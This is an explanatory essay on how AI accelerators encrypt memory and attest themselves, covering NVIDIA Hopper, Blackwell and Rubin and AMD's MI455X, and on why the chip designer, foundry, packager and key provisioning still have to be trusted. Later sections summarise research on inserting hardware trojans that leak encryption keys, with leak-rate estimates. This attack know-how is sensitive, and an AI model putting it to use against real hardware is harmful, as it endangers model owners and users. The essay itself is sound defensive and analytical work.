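# What must still be trusted when an AI accelerator encrypts its memory: the compute die, its keys and its attestation roots

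## How AI accelerators encrypt memory, and who makes the chip

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA and AMD. Some of the matrices they multiply contain a model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and store what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

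The weights of a large model do not fit on the compute die, the piece of silicon on which an accelerator calculates. In its white paper on the Instinct MI455X, AMD lists 192 MB of level-2 cache and 432 GB of external memory, more than two thousand times as much. This external memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips. The stacks are external to the die, often by only a few millimetres, but sit in the same package, the sealed unit that goes onto a circuit board. Other data leave the package over PCIe (the standard connection to the server's main processor) or over links between GPUs such as NVIDIA's NVLink.

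Someone with physical access can try to intercept data on any of these wires. PCIe analysers are ordinary laboratory equipment, but the wires between a compute die and its memory can only be reached by opening the package. To protect the data, a circuit on the die called a crypto engine encrypts it on the way out and decrypts it on the way in. Accelerators differ widely in which wires their engines cover.

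### Encrypting and checking one block

Symmetric encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into unreadable data (ciphertext) and back with a single secret key. Memory encryption usually uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a function that takes a key and 128 bits and returns 128 bits that look random to anyone without the key. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that encrypting the weights directly with AES would leave patterns visible, because equal blocks of plaintext would give equal blocks of ciphertext. Direct encryption would also slow down every read, because decryption could not begin until the data had arrived.

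Designers therefore use counter mode, in which the data never enter AES at all. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, write it as

V = U ⊕ AESₖ(PA ‖ VN)

where U is the plaintext, V the ciphertext and k the key. PA is the block's physical address in memory, VN is a version number that rises with each write to that address, and ‖ joins the two into one number. AES turns this number into a pad of random-looking bits. The symbol ⊕ (exclusive or, XOR) combines pad and data bit by bit: equal bits give 0, different bits give 1. If the data are 1011 and the pad is 0110, the ciphertext is 1101, and applying the pad a second time gives 1011 again.

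To read a block of encrypted weights, the accelerator requests it by its address. While the memory fetches the ciphertext, the crypto engine computes the pad, so a single XOR decrypts the weights when they arrive. The weights then go in plaintext to buffers on the die and on to the arithmetic units, which multiply them by the current layer's input. The results usually have to be stored in external memory until the next layer needs them, so the engine uses a new version number to compute a fresh pad, encrypts the results with it and writes out the ciphertext. It writes out updated weights the same way during training, but inference, which means running a finished model, does not change the weights.

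A pad must never be used twice under the same key. If it were, an eavesdropper could XOR the two ciphertexts, which would cancel the pads and leave the XOR of the two plaintexts.

Counter mode hides data but does not prevent tampering, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. The engine therefore stores a message authentication code (MAC) with each block. The MAC is a short checksum of the ciphertext, address and version number that only a holder of the key can compute. On each read, the engine recomputes the MAC and compares it with the stored one. Because the MAC covers the address, the check also fails if an attacker moves a valid block to another address.

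An attacker can get around this with a replay attack, which involves recording a block with its version number and MAC, waiting until the chip has overwritten all three, and putting the old set back. The old values still match one another, so the chip accepts stale data as current. Processors can guard against replay with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of checksums over checksums whose top value stays on the die, where the attacker cannot replace it with an old one.

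These protections add memory traffic. Intel's SGX, an earlier protection scheme for ordinary processors, keeps a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes of data, which alone adds 11% to storage and bandwidth. Hua and colleagues found that general-purpose protection of this kind slowed a neural-network accelerator by 20–30%. Their MgX scheme cut the slowdown to below 1% by working out version numbers on the die instead of storing them in external memory. A few counters are enough for this because the accelerator moves large objects in an order fixed by its control logic and never rewrites the weights during inference. An attacker therefore has no stored version numbers to roll back, and the chip needs no tree. One MAC can also cover a whole object instead of 64 bytes.

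### GuardNN: only the accelerator is trusted

A remote customer who wants to use such a chip shares no secret key with it at the start. Public-key cryptography deals with this by using key pairs. The owner keeps the private key and can give the public key to anyone. The owner can sign a message with the private key, which produces a number that anyone can check against the public key and nobody else can forge. Public-key methods also let two parties agree on a new symmetric key over a line that others are watching, and a signature assures the customer that the other party is not an impostor.

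The customer still needs to know that a given public key belongs to a real chip. A certificate is an authority's signed statement that the key belongs to that chip. The authority may hold a certificate from a higher one, and so on up to a root, whose key the customer accepts without further proof.

Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, combined these parts in a complete accelerator design. Each chip contains a unique private key, a random number generator that provides fresh keys, and engines for encrypting and checking external memory. A session runs as follows:

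1. The customer obtains the chip's public key and certificate.
2. The chip erases all earlier keys and data, agrees on a session key with the customer, and sets a new key for its external memory.
3. The customer sends the weights under the session key. The chip decrypts them on the die, encrypts them again under the memory key and stores them outside.
4. After the calculation the chip encrypts the output under the session key and sends it back. If the customer has asked for integrity protection, the chip can also sign checksums of the weights, the input, the output and the sequence of instructions.

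The server's main processor still issues the commands, but no instruction in the chip's instruction set produces plaintext outside the chip, so a hostile server can spoil the result but cannot read it. In a prototype on an FPGA (a reprogrammable chip), encryption without integrity checks reduced throughput by at most 3.1%.

GuardNN states that the accelerator "needs to be designed and fabricated by a trusted manufacturer", who must also embed the private key securely and issue the certificate. It assumes that an attacker cannot reach the chip's internal state, and it does not address side channels such as power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, from which an observer may infer secrets. Six years later, Xuan and colleagues also assume that the accelerator hardware is secure and treat everything attached to it as hostile.

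### NVIDIA's confidential computing on Hopper

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing in its commercial GPUs with the H100, a Hopper-generation chip. The aim is to provide a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks the operator's access to it. NVIDIA's scheme therefore depends on the main processor, which GuardNN treats as untrusted.

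In NVIDIA's reference design for confidential virtual machines, the weights start as an encrypted file. The model's owner holds the key and releases it only after attestation, in which the hardware provides a signed statement identifying itself and the firmware it runs. Software in the virtual machine then decrypts the file. NVIDIA's driver encrypts the weights again under a session key and places them in a bounce buffer, a stretch of unprotected memory that the GPU can read. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, decrypts and checks it, and writes the weights to a part of the HBM called the compute protected region, where they are stored in plaintext.

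NVIDIA encrypts the link using AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, a form of counter mode with a built-in authentication tag. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how it defeats replay. Both ends count messages, and the receiver decrypts with its own count, so a recorded message fails the check when it arrives a second time. Inside the GPU, protection comes from access rules. A hardware firewall blocks the server from addressing the protected region, and the compute engines cannot write outside it. These rules stop software but have no effect on a probe that touches the memory wires.

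Much of what outsiders know about the inside of the H100 comes from Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, who instrumented the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver and compared what they saw with the company's patents and talks. They describe three security processors:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware that the driver loads.
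- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources and negotiates a master secret with the driver, from which the two sides derive the session keys, 44 of them on an H100.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up the protected region, decrypts and verifies incoming data, and has sole access to the chip's identity key, the long-term private key behind its attestation reports.

The division of labour in this list is not certain. In an NVIDIA talk, the FSP sets up confidential mode and handles attestation, while in the patents SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues could not settle the question because the firmware is closed and they could not observe the hand-over between GSP and SEC2. They think the tasks moved from one processor to another over time, and point out that both processors are inside the trusted boundary anyway.

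The researchers also tested the boundary from the server's side. The H100 exposes a 16 MB window of control registers over PCIe, and they read all of it, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on. With the mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and public documentation doesn't explain what all of them do. On the command channel between the driver and the GSP, the commands were encrypted but most of the surrounding metadata was not. An attacker could follow activity on the channel and might be able to repeat, reorder or suppress commands. The exposed information did not give the researchers the model's weights.

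NVIDIA's stated threat model covers software attacks, replay, rollback to old software and "basic physical attacks", by which Nertney and Mandakolathur mean devices inserted into the PCIe or main-memory connections. It excludes denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks", which Gu and colleagues describe as decapsulation, or opening the package to probe its internal wiring or the HBM. They justify this exclusion on the grounds that the packaging is dense and layered, and that an attacker has a high chance of destroying the chip. That justification depends on the attacker's skill and on how many chips the attacker can afford to ruin.

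### What Blackwell, Rubin and AMD's MI455X encrypt

Encryption has since spread to more links. When eight Hopper GPUs work for one customer, they send traffic to each other over NVLink in plaintext. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts this traffic for groups of up to eight GPUs. With a compatible main processor, Blackwell can also encrypt PCIe traffic in the link hardware, which makes the bounce buffer unnecessary.

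Confidential computing slows inference modestly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads on eight B200 GPUs with it on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its throughput. Training on all eight GPUs lost 10–13%, which they attribute entirely to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. NVIDIA's own test of the later B300, reported in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, showed losses of 1–7.5%.

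Rubin, the current generation, extends the protected area to a full rack, which NVIDIA describes as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and the links between them. The company also now offers confidential computing without virtual machines. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), on 21 October 2026 it launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets an AI developer run its model directly on a dedicated server while keeping the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary.

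AMD's MI455X, launched on 23 July 2026, has comparable features: a hardware root of trust for checking firmware, a TEE that extends to input and output, and optional AES-256-GCM encryption on the links that join up to 72 GPUs.

On Hopper, data in the HBM itself is not encrypted. Gu and colleagues traced a path in which copy engines decrypt data into the protected region, where the compute engines use it. This contradicts a blog post by the cloud provider Spheron, which claims that the H100 encrypts every write to HBM. For Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid's list of encrypted boundaries includes PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink, but not HBM, although their introduction loosely describes data as staying encrypted in GPU memory.

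VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that NVIDIA's Rubin rack "encrypts every bus", which a reader could take to include the memory interface. NVIDIA itself said at the launch that the system maintains "data security across CPU, GPU and the NVLink domain", as quoted in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. In July 2026, NVIDIA published a detailed account of the Rubin GPU that describes its HBM4 memory and confidential-computing features without connecting the two. AMD's white paper also contains no claim that HBM4 is encrypted. As of December 2026, the cautious reading is that the newest accelerators encrypt data that leaves the package, but that plaintext may still cross the wires inside it.

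The low overheads are no evidence either way, since MgX encrypted external memory with less than 1% overhead. Bandwidth may be part of the explanation. Rubin's HBM4 delivers up to 22 TB/s, or about 1.4 trillion AES blocks per second. Encrypting data at that rate would take nearly 700 AES circuits, each finishing one block per cycle at 2 GHz. Xuan and colleagues treat this need for parallel circuits as one of the two main obstacles to memory encryption in accelerators.

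### Who handles the chip before it reaches the data centre

NVIDIA and AMD design their accelerators, and other companies manufacture them. Design engineers describe the circuits in a specialised language, and software from outside suppliers turns that description into a layout, the files that define the shape of every layer of the chip. A large chip also contains licensed blocks, which are ready-made circuits such as memory controllers and link interfaces. The specialist companies that supply them sometimes deliver a finished layout that the buyer cannot easily read. The designer can change anything on the die, including the crypto engine. A block's supplier controls only that block, but the block is on the same die as the plaintext.

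A mask maker, often a department of the foundry (the company that manufactures the silicon), then uses the layout files to produce photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. One altered mask changes every chip printed from it. The foundry uses the masks to build the circuits on wafers. The MI455X's foundry is TSMC, which makes the compute dies in its 2-nanometre process and several of the other dies in its 3-nanometre process. A foundry has the complete layout and keeps the wafers for months, so it has the opportunity to insert a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change to the circuit. It does not yet see secrets that belong to individual chips, because a newly made die has none.

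The wafer is tested next. A machine touches fine needles to the contacts of each die and tests the circuits through special modes that can read and set internal state. Whoever runs the tester has deeper access than any later user, since manufacturers normally close these modes before sale. NVIDIA's GPUs also disable JTAG, the standard debugging port, in confidential mode.

The packager cuts up the wafers and joins the good dies with the memory stacks. The MI455X combines eight compute dies, several supporting dies and twelve stacks of HBM4 using CoWoS-L packaging. CoWoS-L is a TSMC technology, so the foundry and the packager can be the same firm. The packager has direct access to the wires between die and memory, which carry plaintext on Hopper. The memory makers have this access too, and their stacks hold the weights and sit on their own logic die. The finished units then go through final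 test, often at the packager. The test operator runs them at different speeds and temperatures, rejects those that fail, and can use any test modes that are still open.

At some point in this sequence, the chip acquires its long-term secrets and certificates, a process called key provisioning. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU "at the time of manufacturing" by writing it into on-chip elements that can be written only once and keep their data without power. In its public description, NVIDIA does not specify the manufacturing stage or the company that does this. If the key comes from outside the chip, the people and machines that deliver it may be able to copy it.

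Contract manufacturers then mount the packages on boards and build servers around them. One of them is Wistron, which has an $800 million factory in Fort Worth (NVIDIA, 2026). GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* describes Taiwan's large server makers producing Rubin systems at scale. These companies can reach the PCIe wiring, the memory chips that store the GPU's firmware and, on boards that have one, a separate Microchip controller that checks the FSP's firmware before the GPU starts. They can load altered firmware onto a board, but the GPU should not run it without NVIDIA's signature. They would have to open the package to reach the HBM.

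The data-centre operator receives the finished machine and keeps it for years. The operator controls the host software and can reflash firmware, move a GPU from one virtual machine to another, pull it out of its slot, and attach instruments to any cable. Gu and colleagues list most of these powers when they describe the attacker that NVIDIA's design is meant to withstand.

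## Why encryption moves trust instead of removing it

The designs described so far protect a model from the company that runs the server. They do this by relying on the chip, and so on everyone who had a hand in making it. Four premises explain why encryption cannot remove that reliance:

1. The accelerator computes on plaintext.
2. The key that decrypts the data is therefore usable on the die.
3. A remote user can judge the die only by its outputs and its signed statements.
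4. A die altered to leak can produce the same outputs and statements as an honest one.

If all four are true, whoever controls the die, its keys or its attestation root can defeat the encryption without the user noticing.

### The premises one by one

A chip can't do useful arithmetic on ordinary ciphertext. In the earlier example, the pad 0110 turned the data 1011 (the number 11) into 1101 (13). If the chip doubled the ciphertext, it would get 26, and removing the pad would give 28 instead of the correct 22. So the chip has to decrypt the data before multiplying it. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, describes server processors as working the same way.

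Designers can stop software from reading the key, but the crypto engine still has to use it. Someone who can change the circuit can divert either the key or the decrypted data. The key is much easier to leak because an AES-256 key is 32 bytes long, while the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes. An accomplice who has recorded the encrypted traffic outside the chip needs only the key to decrypt it.

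The signed statements a remote user receives contain a hash (a short fingerprint) of the running code, the processor's model and firmware version, and an identifier. None of these measures the circuit itself. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) warns that attestation alone "cannot guarantee the absence of vulnerabilities or backdoors".

Two imaginary accelerators illustrate the fourth premise. The second has all the circuits of the first, unaltered one, plus a small addition that outputs the memory key when it receives a particular 128-bit number known only to the attacker. Both chips have genuine identity keys and certificates and run the same firmware, so they sign the same statements. A user can send test inputs and compare the results, but after q different guesses the chance of having hit the secret number is only q/2¹²⁸. At a billion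 guesses per second, trying every number would take about 10²² years. The altered chip could instead leak the key through its power consumption or radio emissions, which only someone near the machine can measure. The two chips would then give the same output for every input, so no remote test could tell them apart.

An attacker who has the keys does not need to alter the die. With a copy of one chip's identity key, a program on an ordinary computer can sign whatever the chip would sign. If the attacker can also redirect the connection, as a data-centre operator can, the model's owner will agree a session key with this program and send it the weights. An attacker who has the attestation root's private key can certify a new identity key instead of copying a chip's.

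### Six assumptions behind "trusting the chip"

Trusting the chip means holding several beliefs, each of which can be wrong independently of the others. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists six of them. Bellemare wrote it for blockchain developers, who use TEEs to protect money and private data and would prefer not to trust any manufacturer. His example is Intel's SGX, but the list also applies to accelerators. The "root secret" in the list is the secret on which a chip's other long-term keys depend.

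1. The design is as secure as the maker claims.
2. The manufactured chip matches the design.
3. Nobody learned the root secret during manufacturing.
4. Nobody with physical access can extract the root secret cheaply or easily afterwards.
5. Computations do not leak data through side channels.
6. Nobody can forge an attestation.

A design flaw can expose one customer's data to another even if the factory builds the chip exactly to plan, its keys are well kept and its attestation is truthful. *SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw that can arise when several customers share an accelerator. One customer runs a calculation on part of an on-chip buffer without first loading any data into it, and so reads what the previous customer left there.

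Conversely, a foundry can add a trojan to a flawless design, as with the altered chip above, and leave the root secret alone. Or the foundry can build the chip as designed while someone copies the secret. Bellemare's example is the research processor Sanctum, whose designers allowed for an "honest-but-curious" manufacturer, which builds every circuit as specified but may try to read the root secret. If it succeeds, it can impersonate a flawless chip.

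The secret can also leak after manufacture. A chip can generate the secret internally, so that nobody at the factory sees it, and store it in fuses. But Bellemare notes that fuses are prone to imaging attacks, so a later owner with suitable equipment may be able to read it.

Banerjee and colleagues measured leakage during computation by recording how much data their accelerator moved to and from memory while it ran VGG16, an image-recognition network. Each layer had its own traffic level, and the bursts within the fifth layer showed that the chip processed it in 32 pieces. A cloud provider could collect this data from ordinary performance counters, even with the data and address lines protected. An attacker can work out the model's structure from the traffic, then use it to design inputs that help to work out the weights. The researchers' defences slowed the accelerator by 3.96% to 34.87%,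 depending on what they had to hide and from whom.

Attestation can fail alone if someone steals the vendor's root key. Every genuine chip still meets the other five assumptions, but users can no longer tell whether they are talking to one. Attestation can also fail along with another assumption, since a leaked root secret usually makes attestation forgeable. Bellemare includes the safety of the chip's keys in his definition of unforgeable attestation. ANSSI traces past attestation failures to hardware attacks and weak cryptography. Its examples include an attack that forced errors in AMD's encrypted virtual machines and a weak signature check on AMD's microcode, the processor's internal firmware.

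### What the research on secure accelerators assumes

Banerjee and colleagues assume that all their platform's hardware comes from a "trusted manufacturer", which "ensures the platform is free from any hardware trojans". They also trust the systems that manage the keys and rely on a certificate authority to vouch for the platform's identity. Of Bellemare's six assumptions, their work mainly tests the one about leakage, and it leaves out power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. GuardNN also assumes a trusted manufacturer.

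Trusting the company whose name is on a chip is a weak reason to believe the chip has no trojans when that company doesn't own the factory. NVIDIA could be honest and still receive altered dies. An honestly run factory can also employ someone malicious, and Bellemare quotes an earlier paper's warning that it "takes only one malicious employee" to compromise a part used in many products.

Industry guidance sets about the same limits. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) covers attackers who monitor a bus or plug a hostile device into a port, as well as "gross" changes in the supply chain, such as an added debugging port. It excludes attacks during chip manufacturing and key injection or generation. According to ANSSI, the vendors' security targets also exclude attackers in the supply chain, such as foundries.

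These limits are reasonable for work on other problems. But they mean that the published results, such as GuardNN's low overhead or the traffic patterns that *SESAME* hides, are evidence about protection from operators and other customers, not from the factory.

### Objection: the chip need not decrypt

Homomorphic encryption makes the first premise false because it lets a computer calculate with ciphertexts without the decryption key. Adding an encryption of 3 to an encryption of 4 gives an encryption of 7, and multiplying them gives an encryption of 12. An altered die that received only such ciphertexts would have nothing readable to leak.

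Most recent work on running language models under homomorphic encryption uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of approximate numbers into one ciphertext. CKKS can only add, multiply and shift these numbers, so programmers have to approximate a neural network's other functions with polynomials. A ciphertext also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the computer has to refresh it, a slow step called bootstrapping.

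Computing on encrypted data has become faster quickly but is still slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one H100 took 366.4 seconds to run Meta's Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, on a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments). Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. An H100 processes a prompt of this length in plaintext in a fraction of a second.

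For someone who wants to protect weights, a bigger problem than speed is that the server in Fan and colleagues' system holds them in plaintext. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. The encryption covers the user's prompt, so an altered die could copy the weights as easily as it could without encryption. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) likewise describes the model's confidentiality as "operational rather than cryptographic". In that system, which took 1.86 hours to process one encrypted example on an A100-class GPU, the client helps with parts of the calculation, and a determined client could reconstruct the weights piece by piece.

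The owner can also encrypt the weights. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) treats this as a choice that affects only latency, but the effect is large because the chip must then multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) says this carries "substantially higher computational overhead". In *FAME*, Xu, Kannan and Prasanna (2025) cite several tens of seconds for multiplying two encrypted 64 × 64 matrices on an ordinary processor, which they call about 1,000 times slower than plaintext. That ratio looks too low, since the plaintext product takes only 262,144 multiplications and should finish in well under a millisecond. Their own accelerator was on average 221 times faster than the processor.

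Storage grows too. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, uses full-size ciphertexts made of two lists of 65,536 numbers, each up to 1,763 bits long. Such a ciphertext takes about 29 MB to hold 32,768 values, or 880 bytes per value, compared with two bytes for an ordinary 16-bit weight. At this rate the weights of Llama-3-8B would grow from 16 GB to about 7 TB, although smaller ciphertexts might be enough for part of the work.

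Homomorphic encryption also needs a trusted chip, because some device must hold the secret key and decrypt the result. All six assumptions apply to that device. This is still an improvement, since decrypting a short answer is a small job and the key's owner can choose the device. But homomorphic encryption does not show that the server ran the right calculation. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists the ability to show this as an advantage of TEEs.

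### Splitting the data between servers

Secure multi-party computation is another way to deny the first premise. It splits every number into shares held by different servers, so that none of them can read it. For example, 7 can be shared modulo 16 by giving one server 12 and the other 11, because 12 + 11 = 23 and 23 − 16 = 7. Each share alone is a random number. The servers can add shares separately, but to multiply they have to exchange messages and use up random numbers prepared in advance.

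*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses two servers and assumes that at most one is corrupt, and that even that one follows the protocol. A dealer supplies fresh random material for every inference. The weights are public by default, though the method also works with shared weights.

An altered die in one server would see only random shares. But if both servers use accelerators from the same foundry, whoever altered one chip may have altered the other and could combine what the two chips leak. The usual requirement that the servers do not collude would have to extend to their chip suppliers, so the servers would need chips from different foundries and different vendors.

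Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems of both kinds, 49 of which protect the weights as well as the input. They collected published costs for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and projected them to 70 billion:

| Method | Time per token, 7–13 billion | Data sent per token | Projected time per token, 70 billion |
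|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers and a dealer | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB | about 115 s |
| Three servers | 164 s | 2.1 GB | about 27 min |
| Two parties, with homomorphic encryption | 832 s | 5.6 GB | about 2.3 h |
| Homomorphic encryption alone, one query at a time | about 28 min | not given | about 4 h |

The times for two servers and a dealer exclude preparation, which produces another 255–419 GB of key material per query. The systems protect different things and their designers measured them differently, so the rows are not a ranking. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 pairs was directly comparable. They put the overall overhead for a 70-billion-parameter model at three to five orders of magnitude above plaintext.

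The largest model size in the main comparison has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. Data collection ended in July 2026, so the comparison omits the faster results of Fan and You and their colleagues, but those are for an 8-billion-parameter model. As of December 2026, computing on encrypted data can hide short prompts from a chip, though slowly, but it is far from practical for hiding the weights of a leading model.

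### Objection: the new trust is easier to justify

Encryption can still be worth having even if all four premises are true, because far fewer people can alter a die than can tap a PCIe cable. Tapping the cable takes laboratory equipment and some time alone with the server, and many data-centre employees could arrange both. Altering a die takes access to the layout or the masks and an understanding of a very complex chip. It also has to happen months before anyone knows which customer will use the chip.

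The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make the operator's route to the data no longer "economically or logically viable", and adds that states and some academic institutions may judge the costs differently. ANSSI recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defence, but advises against relying on them if the customer considers the cloud provider potentially hostile.

"Harder" is thus a judgement about money, skill, opportunity and the fear of being caught. It does not rest on the mathematics of AES, and it varies with the attacker. A foundry caught altering chips could lose its customers, which is a strong deterrent for a company acting on its own but a weaker one if a government compels it to act. ANSSI says that confidential computing does not address attackers who can coerce suppliers, and that the scheme works only if the cloud provider does not collude with the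 manufacturer.

Altering silicon is difficult, but someone could copy identity keys from a provisioning machine, or the root key from the vendor, by breaking into a computer or bribing an employee. A tapped cable exposes one server, an altered mask affects every chip made with it, and a stolen root key casts doubt on every chip that the root certifies. Encryption therefore gives a lot of protection to an owner who mainly fears a dishonest technician, but much less to one who fears a state with power over the foundry or the vendor.

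### Which premise each remedy attacks

The two imaginary chips are a useful test of the proposed remedies, because a remedy against a compromised factory must either make the two chips distinguishable or make the leak harmless.

| Remedy | Premise it attacks | Effect on the two chips |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The accelerator computes on plaintext | Neither chip can read the encrypted data |
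| Multi-party computation | The accelerator computes on plaintext | The altered chip can leak only random shares |
| Inspecting the silicon | The user has only outputs and signed statements to go by | An inspector may find the added circuit |
| Hiding the design from the foundry | An altered die can pass for an honest one | The foundry has more trouble adding a leak that works and stays hidden |
| Physically unclonable functions | None | Both chips can have one, and the altered chip still leaks |
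| Remote attestation | None | Both chips sign the same statements |
| Limits on the server's network traffic | None | The altered chip still copies the key but has fewer ways to send it out |

Remedies that leave all of the premises in place can still block particular attacks. A physically unclonable function can keep the manufacturer from learning the root secret, which would stop Sanctum's curious manufacturer. Bellemare points out that it does not prove that the rest of the chip matches the design, unless the key somehow depends on the entire circuit. Masking splits a secret into random shares inside the chip so that side channels reveal less, but a foundry willing to change the circuit could change the masking too.

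Bellemare therefore wants to combine several remedies. The design would be public, so that an inspector could compare the silicon with it. The chip would derive its key from a physically unclonable function, and after the inspection its public key would go into a public record. A remote user could then check that a signed statement comes from an inspected chip. The user would have to trust the inspector and the record instead of the manufacturer's word about the hardware.

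## A compromised foundry or packager

The altered accelerator imagined above contains a hardware trojan. Most trojans have a trigger, which determines when it acts, and a payload, the circuit that does the damage. According to *TroLLoc* (2024), a study of ways to protect chip layouts, a trojan can leak information, slow the chip down or stop it from working.

Some triggers are always on, but most stealthy trojans respond to rare values inside the circuit, rare inputs or long sequences of events, according to *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026). A simple trigger fires when two internal wires both carry a 1. A more elaborate one counts these events and fires after a set number. Factory tests run a limited set of patterns through each chip, so they may never activate such a trojan.

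A trojan that steals data also needs a way to get it out. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) describes a basic version built around a multiplexer, a switch that connects one of several signals to an output. The switch normally outputs the ordinary result, but it outputs the secret when one rare pattern appears on the inputs. In an accelerator, stolen data could leave in network traffic, on the wires to external memory, or as small changes in power consumption.

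### From one employee to a hostile foundry

Every chip printed from an altered mask contains the trojan, including any that a suspicious buyer cuts open. A foundry could avoid detection in most such inspections by altering only some chips, but it would have to process certain wafers differently and make sure the altered chips reach the right customer.

Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, tested what a single foundry employee could do with only the finished layout files. They designed a chip with four encryption circuits, two for AES and two for PRESENT, a cipher for small devices. Acting as the attacker, they then added a trojan to each circuit in space the original layout had left empty. After each encryption, the trojan leaked two bits of the key by drawing one of four levels of extra power. A partner foundry made the chip in a 65-nanometre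 process, and the trojans worked on all 25 samples.

The design software took 1 hour and 11 minutes for the whole attack, compared with more than five hours for the original layout. This excludes the time needed to find the key in the layout, which depends on the attacker's skill. AES circuits are easy to recognise because their structure is regular. The trojans did not change the chip's results, so a test that checks only results could not find them. The researchers expect that dissecting a chip would reveal them.

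Reading such a signal from an accelerator would be much harder. The test chip ran one encryption circuit at a time, and the researchers designed its trojans to draw at most 249 microwatts. An accelerator draws around a kilowatt, about four million times as much, and its consumption changes constantly with the workload. An attacker would need a stronger signal, many measurements or another way to get the data out. The experiment is better evidence of how easily a trojan can be inserted. One person with the layout and commercial software can add a working one in hours, at least on a small chip.

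*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) assumes an even more limited attacker, who can only replace standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which software assembles a layout, with others from the same library. The attacker could be a foundry employee, or an outsider who intercepts the layout files or breaks into the foundry's file storage. The researchers used such swaps to build a backdoor into Ibex, a small open-source processor. The backdoor gives a program privileges it should not have. The same kind of attack could target an accelerator's security processors, because one of them can use the identity key.

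A wholly hostile foundry faces none of these limits. It can change the layout, the masks or the chemical treatment of individual transistors, and it does not have to hide the change from its own staff. Dorschel and colleagues leave this attacker out of their study because "no practical defenses are feasible" against an unrestricted attacker.

### Stealing the key instead of the weights

A model with one trillion 8-bit weights contains 8 × 10¹² bits. A trojan that leaks 1,000 bits per second would take about 254 years to send all the weights, but it could send a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second.

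| Leak rate | 256-bit key | One trillion 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | about 4 minutes | about 254,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | 0.26 seconds | about 254 years |
| 1 million bits per second | 0.26 milliseconds | about 93 days |
| 1 billion bits per second | 0.26 microseconds | about 2.2 hours |

At the fastest rate, the trojan could send the weights over the network unless the operator limits outgoing traffic. At the slower rates, only small secrets are worth stealing, which makes the crypto engine and the key storage the most valuable targets on the die. They hold the smallest secrets that unlock everything else, and these are in a fixed place, so the attacker does not have to understand the rest of the chip.

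The trojan could also steal users' text directly, because the text is small. A token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 takes 17 bits, so at 1,000 bits per second the trojan could leak a 1,000-token prompt in 17 seconds. It would first have to pick out the prompt from the other data passing through the chip, which is harder than copying a key register.

A stolen memory or session key is useless without the ciphertext, so someone has to record the encrypted weights as they cross the wires, for example on the PCIe connection while the server loads the model. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights fills 1,000 GB, more than two MI455X packages can hold, so the attacker would need a recording and a key for each of at least three accelerators. This is demanding, but memory and link encryption is meant to stop attackers who can tap the wires, and the trojan removes that protection.

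Changing keys every session limits the damage a stolen key can do. GuardNN chooses a new memory key for each session, and an H100 derives new session keys with the driver, so a stolen key decrypts only what the accomplice recorded in that session. The trojan also has to send the key out before the next session replaces it. If the operator restarts the machine once a day, the trojan must leak at least one bit every five and a half minutes to get all 256 bits out in time, so daily restarts stop only very slow leaks.

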